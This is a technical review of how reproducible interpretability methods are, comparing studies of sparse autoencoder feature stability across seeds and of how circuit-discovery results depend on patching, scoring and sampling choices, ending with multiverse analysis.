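In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with different seeds, each with about 32,000 latents, on an MLP in Pythia-160M. Only 42% of the latents appeared in both. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the other eight runs. That share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

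Some latents without a counterpart were easy to explain. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. The closest partner the matching could assign it had a similarity of about 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

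Other researchers report much higher agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues found an average reappearance probability of about 0.75 across 96 top-k autoencoders on GPT-2. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports matches for 94% of latents between autoencoders of equal size. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistency of 0.80.

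| Study | Autoencoders | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 131,000 latents, Llama 3 8B | Latents with the same partner by encoder and by decoder, both similarities at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 latents, GPT-2 | Latents with any decoder match of at least 0.7 | 75% |
| Leask and colleagues | ReLU, GPT-2 | Latents with any decoder match above 0.7 | 94% |
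| Song and colleagues | 16,384 latents, Pythia-160M | Average decoder similarity after one-to-one matching | 0.80 |

The 30% and the 75% are comparable as shares of latents, because the average reappearance probability equals the average share of latents that find a match in another run, but the studies used different matching rules. Paulo and Belrose matched encoder directions and decoder directions separately, each one-to-one, and required both matchings to choose the same partner. Gerasimov and colleagues matched only decoder directions and let several latents share a partner. Sharing partners made little difference, since one-to-one matching gave Gerasimov and colleagues nearly the same set of matched latents (an overlap of 0.978). The encoder requirement could matter more. The studies also used different models, different places within the model and dictionaries of very different sizes,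 so it is impossible to tell from these two numbers how much of the gap comes from the matching rules.

The 0.80 is the average similarity across pairs, not the share of latents that pass a threshold. The average is 0.80 if 70% of pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the rest have 0.45, but also if every pair has a similarity of 0.80. With a threshold of 0.7, 70% of the latents pass in the first case and all of them pass in the second.

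### What stable and unstable latents do

In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, roughly half of the latents were stable, 8–10% were unstable, and the remaining 40% or so fell in between. The division between stable and unstable latents is therefore less sharp than the labels suggest.

Stable and unstable latents tend to respond to different things. Automatically written descriptions of unstable latents are often about spelling, such as the substring "Tor" at the start of a word, while descriptions of stable latents are more often about phrases and grammar, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable latents.

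To measure how much each group matters, they deleted N randomly chosen stable latents from the reconstruction and, separately, 4N unstable ones. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so deleting four times as many unstable latents more than compensates for their lower activity. Deleting the unstable latents still barely changed the explained variance, while deleting the stable ones reduced it substantially. The same difference appeared in how well GPT-2 predicted the next token when they patched the reduced reconstructions into it. Both measures average over ordinary text, so they could miss an unstable latent that matters for one rare task.

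They then tested whether the unstable latents of different runs occupy the same region, as the two dictionaries did in the plane. They found the few directions that capture most of the variance among one run's unstable directions. These fitted another run's unstable latents almost as well as the first run's.

This region is much larger than a plane, with an effective dimension of 59–65% of GPT-2's 768, or about 450–500, compared with 80–81% for stable latents. A random subspace of 475 dimensions would contain 62% of the squared length of an average direction, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. The evidence for a shared region is that the fit across runs was very close to the fit within a single run.

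A test on artificial data shows that crowding can produce this pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true directions. Latents for the 20 crowded features reappeared only about 25% of the time, although together they spanned the same region across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the test shows crowding is a sufficient cause but doesn't prove that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

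Reappearance across seeds also passed a control that automated descriptions had failed. Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable latents over a wide range of thresholds.

### Sparsity rules

How many latents survive a new seed depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. For the same layer of GPT-2 and the same dictionary size, Gerasimov and colleagues found:

| Type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
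|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a λ‖z‖₁ penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Hierarchical top-k | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| Top-k | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Top-k | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |

Hierarchical top-k trains one dictionary to work at several values of k. The most stable type of autoencoder reconstructs worst, and raising k improves reconstruction but makes latents less stable. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU autoencoders agreed more across seeds than top-k ones, even at similar sparsity, and that agreement fell as k rose. This fits the plane example, where the two dictionaries tie only because the autoencoder is allowed to combine two latents.

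*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but almost none were at k = 256. Six statistics from a single run predicted which latents were stable with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone. Most of this predictive power came from how crowded a latent's neighbourhood was. A researcher who cannot do many runs could use such statistics to flag doubtful latents, then retrain if a conclusion depends on one of them.

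### Dictionary size

Autoencoders that agree across seeds can still disagree if they have different numbers of latents. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and added latents from the larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If the reconstruction error fell, the added latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if the error rose, the latent duplicated information already in it.

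Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to "make sure", and the closest latent in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the unmatched latents to the smallest autoencoder reduced its error by almost 10%, so small dictionaries are incomplete.

Large dictionaries have the opposite problem, because many of their latents can be broken down further. Leask and colleagues treated the 49,152 decoder directions of one autoencoder as data and trained a second autoencoder on them, with 2,304 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein became a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things. Each sum used four directions on average, though the sums explained only 55% of the variance. The new directions also resembled the latents of small autoencoders trained directly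 on GPT-2, which is stronger evidence than the sparse sums, because any sparse autoencoder would return those.

Dictionary size has no simple effect on stability across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger dictionaries. But when Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of stable latents fell only from 45% to 43% in layer 7 of GPT-2, while it fell from 51% to 32% in the same layer of Pythia-160M.

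### Training data

More training usually makes runs agree more, up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features stopped falling at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens.

A sparse autoencoder needs far less data to reconstruct activations well than to learn reproducible latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of latents that matched the reference on Gemma-2-2B under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

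| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Even the smallest BatchTopK autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of its latents, but the average decoder similarity was only 0.45.

These percentages may overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights.

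Ghosh and colleagues also proved that more data should make two dictionaries converge under two conditions. Training must come close to the lowest possible loss, and all dictionaries that achieve the lowest loss must contain the same directions. The plane example fails the second condition, so no amount of data would ensure that its dictionaries converge.

### Consistency as a target

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency between runs as routinely as reconstruction error. If latents change with every run, researchers must reinterpret the dictionary each time, and any circuit built from the latents is unstable too. Unlike Paulo and Belrose, who are pessimistic, Song and colleagues maintain that high consistency is attainable.

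Part of their case is a theorem about an ideal top-k autoencoder. If no two different combinations of k directions produce the same activation, the data cover enough combinations, and reconstruction is perfect, then the dictionary is unique apart from the order and scaling of its entries. The first condition fails for k = 2 or more whenever three directions lie in a plane, because one of them is always a combination of the other two. Real autoencoders also never reconstruct perfectly.

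In a small test with 16 known features, top-k autoencoders matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for ReLU autoencoders. Agreement between runs rose with agreement with the true features, so it is a useful substitute when the true features are unknown. But this test gave the autoencoders the right dictionary size and k. With 160 latents for 80 features, the average similarity was 0.95 to the true features and 0.77 between runs, partly because the first comparison uses the 80 best latents and the second uses all 160. Low agreement between runs can therefore come from spare latents, even when the dictionary has found every feature.

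The 0.80 on Pythia-160M is a best case, because Song and colleagues chose each autoencoder's settings using the same consistency score. Average similarity also ranged from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. They ranked top-k above ReLU, but Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. A likely reason is that Song and colleagues' average includes latents that are hardly ever active, and their ReLU dictionary had many of these.

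Some researchers worry that requiring stability would stifle exploration. Song and colleagues accept a single run for exploration but want claims about causes or safety to be backed by measured stability. Barez and colleagues also recommend reporting stability, along with the shares of dead and duplicate latents, and describing a dictionary as one valid approximation among several.

### Making dictionaries more stable

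One remedy restricts where the directions can point. In the archetypal autoencoder of Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, every dictionary entry must be a weighted average of real activations:

D = WA

Here the rows of A are activations, and each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. A relaxed version allows small departures from these weighted averages. On the vision model DINOv2, ordinary top-k autoencoders had an average similarity of only about 0.5 across four seeds. The archetypal versions were much more stable, and the relaxed one reconstructed about as well as ordinary autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from the archetypal method on text.

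Another approach is to combine the latents of separately trained autoencoders, as earlier work on ensembles did. Gerasimov and colleagues pool the latents, remove near-duplicates, keep the 16,384 that reappear most often and briefly train the resulting dictionary. It contained few unstable latents and explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. It scored slightly higher on probing with one latent (0.673 against 0.656) and slightly lower on spurious correlation removal (0.258 against 0.269). By Chanin's estimate, the probing difference is too small to mean much. The method avoids the usual trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but it requires training several autoencoders first.

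Researchers can also make runs agree without learning anything about the network, most simply by using the same seed twice. This can happen by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had initialised every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection with one seed, which probably helped another team match latents between layers. Training two autoencoders together with a penalty for disagreement has a similar weakness, because the training itself rewards agreement. A method for making runs more consistent should therefore be tested on known features as well as scored for consistency.

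### Noise, a choice of axes, or the wrong units

Unstable latents seem to be more than noise, which is a reason not to discard them. Noise could explain their rarity and weak effects, but not why they occupy a similar region in every run or why some have clear meanings. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained their pooled dictionary further, some latents moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

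The recurring region is better evidence that different runs produce different axes for the same part of the activations. If so, a researcher can make a claim about the region but not about one latent in it. If the latent for repeated names has no match in a second run, for example, the researcher can check whether a few of the second run's latents together span its direction. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, ten latents would capture only about 1.3% of the squared length of a random direction, so capturing 90% would be strong evidence that the second run's latents represent the same information. The test is not very informative for a subspace of several hundred dimensions, which would capture a large share of even a random direction.

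Paulo and Belrose conclude more generally that there may be no single correct list of features. The seed experiments alone don't establish this, since about half of the latents on GPT-2 return in almost every run. The results on dictionary size are stronger evidence because they also apply to stable latents. A latent may appear reliably at one dictionary size and still not be a basic unit of the network's computation.

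### Stable errors

A latent can reappear with every seed because the training objective favours the same error each time. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and each shape needs two active latents for a blue square, while a dictionary with one latent for each of the nine combinations needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours the combinations.

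The sparsity penalty is lower for the second dictionary. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each has an activation of 1, the separate latents add 1 + 1 = 2 to ‖z‖₁. A single latent pointing along their sum adds √2 ≈ 1.41 and reconstructs the activation just as well. Training could then produce the same nine latents with every seed, giving a reappearance probability of 1, even though the network has no unit for "blue square".

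Something similar may happen in real models. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) compared ordinary ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 with ones trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. The ordinary autoencoders learned similar latents from different seeds, but needed 69 active latents per token to preserve the output about as well as the others did with 28. Many of their reproducible latents therefore describe patterns in the activations that have little effect on the model's output.

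The autoencoders trained only on the output learned quite different latents with each seed, and the later layers processed the altered activations differently from the original ones. When Braun and colleagues also penalised errors in those layers, the latents became consistent again, with 37 active per token. Two objectives thus produced dictionaries that were stable across seeds but different from each other, so retraining with new seeds could not show which was closer to the features GPT-2 uses.

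## Varying the circuit-discovery procedure

Circuit searches based on patching or gradients, unlike sparse autoencoders, involve no training, so running one twice on the same prompts gives the same circuit. To test a circuit's robustness, researchers have to vary the prompts and the choices they make at six stages.

| Stage | Common options |
|---|---|
| Corrupted input | Swap a word for a similar one, or add random noise to its embedding |
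| Replacement value | Zero, an average, or the value from the corrupted input |
| Output metric | Logit difference, probability of the right answer, or KL divergence (how far the whole output distribution moves) |
| Scoring | Patch every edge, or estimate the effects from gradients |
| Combining prompts | Mean score, median score, or the share of prompts on which a component ranks high |
| Selection | A fixed number of edges, a threshold, or a tolerated loss of performance |

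### Early evidence that the choices matter

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) was the first systematic comparison of activation patching methods. Zhang and Nanda ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored one activation from the original prompt, and measured how much of the original behaviour returned. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", they either added noise to the landmark's embedding or replaced the landmark with the Colosseum. The peak effect in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL was two to five times higher with noise than with the replacement.

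Noise may disrupt the model as well as remove information. In the indirect object task, the name mover heads normally give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention. When noise corrupted the second "John", the heads gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a word swap, but only about half of it after noise.

The choice of metric also affects which heads are detected. GPT-2 small has two heads that work against the correct name, and measuring effects by probability missed one of them after a word swap. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here required a drop of at least 0.027. The correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so almost no head could lower it that far. The missed head lowered it by 0.022. Logit difference has no lower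 bound, and using it detected both heads.

The choice of word to corrupt also changed the result. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while corrupting the other two names revealed all three with almost every technique. Zhang and Nanda recommended swapping words, measuring logit difference and trying the corruption on several different words.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how researchers test a circuit after finding it. The seven published studies they reviewed each used a different ablation procedure. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads outside their circuit with average values and found that the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues changed one detail of this test at a time.

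| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from single three-name sentences instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that put the repeated name first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

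Ablating edges at the specified positions matches the published claim most closely, yet the median score on this test was well over 100%.

The order of averaging can change the score a lot. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.2 and 0.3. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 80% and 300%, which average to 190%. Some sentences in the real test had scores of tens of thousands of percent.

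*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traced such extremes to small denominators. The worst scores usually came from sentences on which the full model's output hardly differed between the original and corrupted inputs. The raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those sentences than elsewhere, so Wu and colleagues consider this variation largely benign. That seems right for the extremes, but Miller and colleagues also found that scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned as much as 50 percentage points, which small denominators are less likely to explain.

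The choice of ablation can determine which circuit is correct. In the network Tracr compiles from a program for counting x's, one edge carries only token positions to the attention head. Positions are the same in every input of a given length, so patching this edge from another input changes nothing, and the edge seems unnecessary. But setting the edge to zero destroys the positions, and the program fails. Miller and colleagues compared three discovery methods with the circuit defined by patching, and all three recovered it perfectly. The same methods had seemed to make errors when compared with the circuit defined by zero ablation.

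The choice of ablation therefore depends on the claim. Zero ablation suits a claim about everything GPT-2 small needs to produce "Mary", including what makes it output a name at all. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences suits a claim about how the model selects between two names.

### Where the gradient estimate errs

Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt, a + δ its replacement, and M the output metric. The exact patching score and its first-order approximation are

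Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a),  Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching, which applies this approximation to edges. The error is

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, which measures how sharply M curves.

Suppose the metric is M(a) = 4a − a², where a is a component's activation, and patching replaces the original activation of 2 with 0. The metric falls from 4 to 0, so Δ = −4. The slope at a = 2 is zero, so the gradient estimate is also zero, even though the whole score depends on this component. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this as a known failure of edge attribution patching. Using the slope at the replacement value instead gives −8, twice the true effect. Integrated gradients averages the slope over the path from 2 to 0 and gives the correct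 −4.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from nonlinear steps later in the network, not from the component itself. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation with the curvature that matters (r = 0.04), and using it as a correction produced errors above 750%. They instead calculate δᵀHδ for the whole network, which takes one more backward pass. They also use it to flag doubtful estimates:

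R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

The estimate is probably sound if R is far below 1, but if R is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. A researcher can correct or patch only the components with a high R. A version that applies the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

Integrated gradients can also rank components wrongly. Suppose two components add u² and 1.5v² to the metric, and u and v both go from 0 to 1 as the input moves from corrupted to original. Patching would change the metric by 1 and 1.5. If u rises steadily but v rises as the cube of the distance travelled, integrated gradients scores them 1 and 0.75, in the wrong order, because it weights every part of the path equally even though v covers only an eighth of its range in the first half. Conductance weights each gradient by how far the activation moved at that step,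 which gives 1 and 1.5. Wu and colleagues proved that conductance always ranks such additive components correctly. When they searched four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits that conductance found in different samples overlapped at least as much as those found by integrated gradients, and often more.

Changing the scoring method can alter a circuit more than changing the task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested five language models on six tasks, comparing integrated gradients with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation. Each circuit consisted of the heads and MLPs that ranked in the top tenth on at least half the prompts. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a mean overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for integrated gradients' circuits for two different tasks. Much of the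 overlap between tasks comes from MLPs that integrated gradients selects for nearly any task. These MLPs made up more than 90% of the integrated gradients circuits in the two Gemma models.

Software such as the library presented in *CircuitKIT* (2026) now makes it easy to run several discovery methods on one task and compare the results. The library's gradient-based methods share assumptions, so it is better to compare one of them with a search that patches edges directly than to compare them with each other.

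### Resampling the prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They first calculated exact edge scores in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification and for Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a date with a later year. Across inputs, an edge's score typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

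An average can be reliable even when values vary widely between inputs. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of about 3% of the mean. The circuit becomes unstable when many edges have averages close to the cut-off, because small errors can then change which edges are included.

They measured this instability with the bootstrap. From a dataset of n prompts, they drew n at random with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and about 37% not at all. They repeated the whole search on 100 resamples and calculated the Jaccard overlap between every pair of resulting circuits. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The experiments covered GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, with subject-verb agreement as a third task. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer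 differs from the full model's.

| What changed | Mean overlap | Mean overlap on the five combinations with paraphrases | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| New dataset | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The first and last columns cover eight combinations of model and task, but paraphrases were available for only five of them. The bootstrap average is 0.56, with values ranging from 0.33 to 1.00, and the 1.00 comes from a circuit with a single edge.

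Méloux, Portet and Peyrard suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. The comparison doesn't establish this. A bootstrap should imitate the variation between fresh samples of the same size, so the first two rows should be similar. The datasets may have differed in size, difficulty or some other way. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, mean circuit error was 0.66 with the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets, a difference that resampling alone is unlikely to produce. Some of the low overlaps therefore come from circuits that reproduced the model badly.

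Averaging can also hide the effect of paraphrasing. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each sentence, the circuits for some groups of subject-verb templates in GPT-2 small had almost no edges in common. An average over many templates could be stable and still describe none of them well. A later section discusses whether such circuits are different mechanisms.

### Changing one setting

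Méloux, Portet and Peyrard also kept the data fixed and changed the settings. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, they compared seven circuits with the median circuit of the set. The number of shared edges below is calculated from the circuit sizes and overlaps.

| Scoring, combination of prompts, replacement value | Edges | Shared with the median circuit | Overlap | Circuit error |
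|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over inputs, sum, average (the median circuit) | 28 | 28 | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs, sum, corrupted | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 |
| Gradients at the two endpoints, sum, corrupted | 16 | 13 | 0.419 | 0.20 |
| Edge attribution patching, sum, corrupted | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs, sum, average for each position | 33 | 14 | 0.298 | 0.41 |
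| Integrated gradients over activations, sum, corrupted | 17 | 4 | 0.098 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs, median, corrupted | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 0.20 |

The last circuit differs from the median circuit in two settings. Changing only one of them, the replacement value, gives the second circuit in the table, whose 16 edges all lie inside the median circuit. The last circuit can therefore share at most three edges with the second, an overlap of at most 0.13, even though these two differ only in whether the researcher adds up the scores across prompts or takes their median.

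Summing scores across prompts favours edges with a large total effect, while taking the median favours edges that matter on most prompts. For example, an edge with an effect of 10 on a quarter of the prompts and none on the rest has a mean score of 2.5 but a median of zero.

The almost equal errors of nearly disjoint circuits may not mean that the circuits work equally well. All five circuits that used corrupted values had the same error and, to two significant figures, the same KL divergence from the full model. Perhaps these small circuits barely change the output that the model would produce with every edge corrupted. Scoring an empty circuit would test this.

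In a third experiment, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard varied the strength of the corruption by adding noise with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 to the embeddings in GPT-2 small. The selected edges changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at about 0.2. They point out that changing the noise also changes the question, because different components may carry the effects of small and large disturbances. A circuit found at one amplitude therefore supports claims only about disturbances of roughly that size.

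### Three reasons for instability

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard distinguish sampling variance, sensitivity to method and non-identifiability. Sampling variance comes from having a limited number of prompts and shrinks as that number grows. Sensitivity to method means that the circuit depends on a setting such as the replacement value, and more prompts will not remove this dependence. Non-identifiability means that several circuits meet the criteria equally well, so the data cannot single out one of them, however many prompts there are.

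Low overlap is compatible with all three explanations. A researcher can repeat the search with twice as many prompts to see whether the overlap rises, then change one setting at a time on the larger dataset. Any remaining instability could come from approximation error. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between bootstrap circuits sometimes formed separate clusters, as they would if the search switched between a few adequate circuits, but a few edges near the cut-off could produce the same pattern.

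### How stable is stable enough?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. This threshold is strict for small circuits. Two 20-edge circuits have an overlap of 0.82 if they share 18 edges, but 0.74 if they share 17. Only one of the eight bootstrap results met the threshold, and it was for a circuit with one edge.

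They acknowledge that the measure treats all edges as equally important. Suppose seven strong edges appear in every resample and 20 weak ones each appear half the time at random. Two such circuits share about 12 of the 22 edges found in at least one of them, an overlap of 0.55, even though their strong edges are identical. If each strong edge counts ten times as much as a weak one, the overlap is 75/85, or 0.88. Something like this may happen in practice. Among 330 circuits found with many combinations of settings for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared at least once, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

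How easily a circuit passes also depends on the size of the dataset, since more prompts usually make the average scores more precise. Taking more resamples measures the instability more accurately but does not reduce it. A circuit can also pass and still be wrong, because if the gradient misses an important edge on every prompt, it will miss that edge in every resample.

For these reasons, the 0.8 threshold is more useful for flagging doubtful circuits than for proving that a circuit is stable. Reporting how often each edge was selected is more informative than reporting the mean overlap, because readers can then rely on the edges that are stable even if the circuit as a whole is not.

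### What a proof fixes

Two papers from 2026 replace some of this sampling with guarantees. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that small edits to the set of prompts will not change the circuit. They delete each prompt with probability p, run an ordinary search on the rest, and repeat this many times. If a component appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits, they include it. If it is absent from more than that share, they exclude it, and otherwise they make no decision. With high confidence, their decisions about a component hold after any

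r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts.

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. A random deletion removes all five edited prompts with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the search then cannot depend on them. The edits can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most 0.41, from 0.95 to 0.54, which is still a majority. On GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones at the same or higher accuracy. But five edits in a set of 1,000 prompts are a small change, and the guarantee does not cover replacing most of the set with prompts that use a new sentence template.

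Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit agrees with the full network throughout a region of inputs. For every input z within a distance ε of a chosen image, the outputs must satisfy

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

where f_C is the circuit, f_G the full network and δ the tolerance. They join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input, then use a verification program to bound the difference between the two outputs. The search removes a component only if the proof still succeeds without it. A similar proof covers a range of replacement values in place of a range of inputs.

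On MNIST digits, a search that checked only sampled inputs took 0.3 seconds and returned circuits of about 13 neurons, but only 19% of these circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. The search with proofs took about ten minutes and returned circuits of about 16 neurons, and all its circuits stayed within the tolerance. Across four image datasets, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance. These were small vision networks, and current verification programs cannot handle large language models.

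A proof shows that the agreement holds for every input in the region, including untested ones. The researcher still chooses the region, the tolerance, the output measure, the replacement values and whether the units are neurons or larger components. A different choice can give a different circuit with an equally valid proof.

A proof does not make the circuit unique either. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a network that combines several components with XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network's output always equals its second input, x₂. One component computes x₂ directly, so it is a complete circuit by itself. Two others compute x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, and combining them also gives x₂. Both circuits agree with the network on every possible input and contain no unnecessary components, yet they have no component in common.

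### An order of checks for reporting a circuit

1. State the task and the kind of claim, then choose the corrupted inputs, replacement values and metric to match. Decide, for example, whether the circuit should explain why the model outputs a name at all.
2. Patch the highest-scoring edges directly, along with those near the cut-off and a sample of low-scoring ones. If the gradient estimates are badly off, correct them before selecting the circuit.
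3. Test the circuit on new prompts, beside an empty circuit, a random one and a circuit for another task. Report the raw metric as well as the percentage, and show the spread across prompts.
4. Repeat the whole search on at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Report the number of prompts, the size of the circuits, their mean overlap and how often each edge appears.
5. Repeat the search separately for each sentence template.
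6. Change one setting at a time. For each new circuit, report its size, its error and the number of edges it shares with the original, then test combinations of the settings that matter.

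## Running every defensible analysis

Changing one setting at a time can make a finding look stable when it would fail if two settings changed together. Multiverse analysis avoids this by running every defensible combination of choices, each called a specification, and reporting all the results. Psychologists developed the method after many of their published findings failed to replicate. Mahale applied it to circuit discovery in August 2026.

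### Multiverses and specification curves

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency* by reanalysing two studies of whether women's religiosity and political views change over the menstrual cycle. The original researchers had reported that fertility affected single women and women in relationships in opposite ways. Their analysis required decisions such as which days of the cycle count as fertile, and whether a woman who is "dating or involved with only one partner" is single. Steegen et al. listed five such decisions and took the alternatives from other papers by the same research group where they could. The second study allowed 270 combinations. Steegen et al. ran 210 of them and dropped the other 60 as inconsistent, because those used one estimate of a woman's cycle length to exclude participants and a different one to date the cycle.

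The published effect on religiosity was statistically significant in only 7 of 120 analyses in the first study and in 42% of analyses in the second. For social attitudes, the result depended almost entirely on how women who gave the ambiguous answer about dating were classified. The effect was significant when they counted as single and disappeared when they counted as being in a relationship. Steegen et al. concluded that researchers should "deflate" a multiverse like this one by improving the measurement. A clearer question about relationships would have cut the 210 analyses to 70.

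They also explained why preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before seeing the data, does not replace a multiverse analysis. Preregistration stops researchers from choosing an analysis for its result, but it doesn't show whether another reasonable analysis would have led to the same conclusion.

In *Specification Curve* (2015; journal version 2020), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson added a standard plot and a statistical test. They include a specification only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another. The upper half of the plot shows all the estimates in order of size, and marks below each estimate show which choices produced it. If one option's marks cluster at one end, that choice strongly influences the result.

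Simonsohn and colleagues' main example was a disputed finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. Critics had published four letters proposing analyses in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn's team ran 1,728 specifications. The effect had the predicted direction in 1,704 of them but was significant in only 37.

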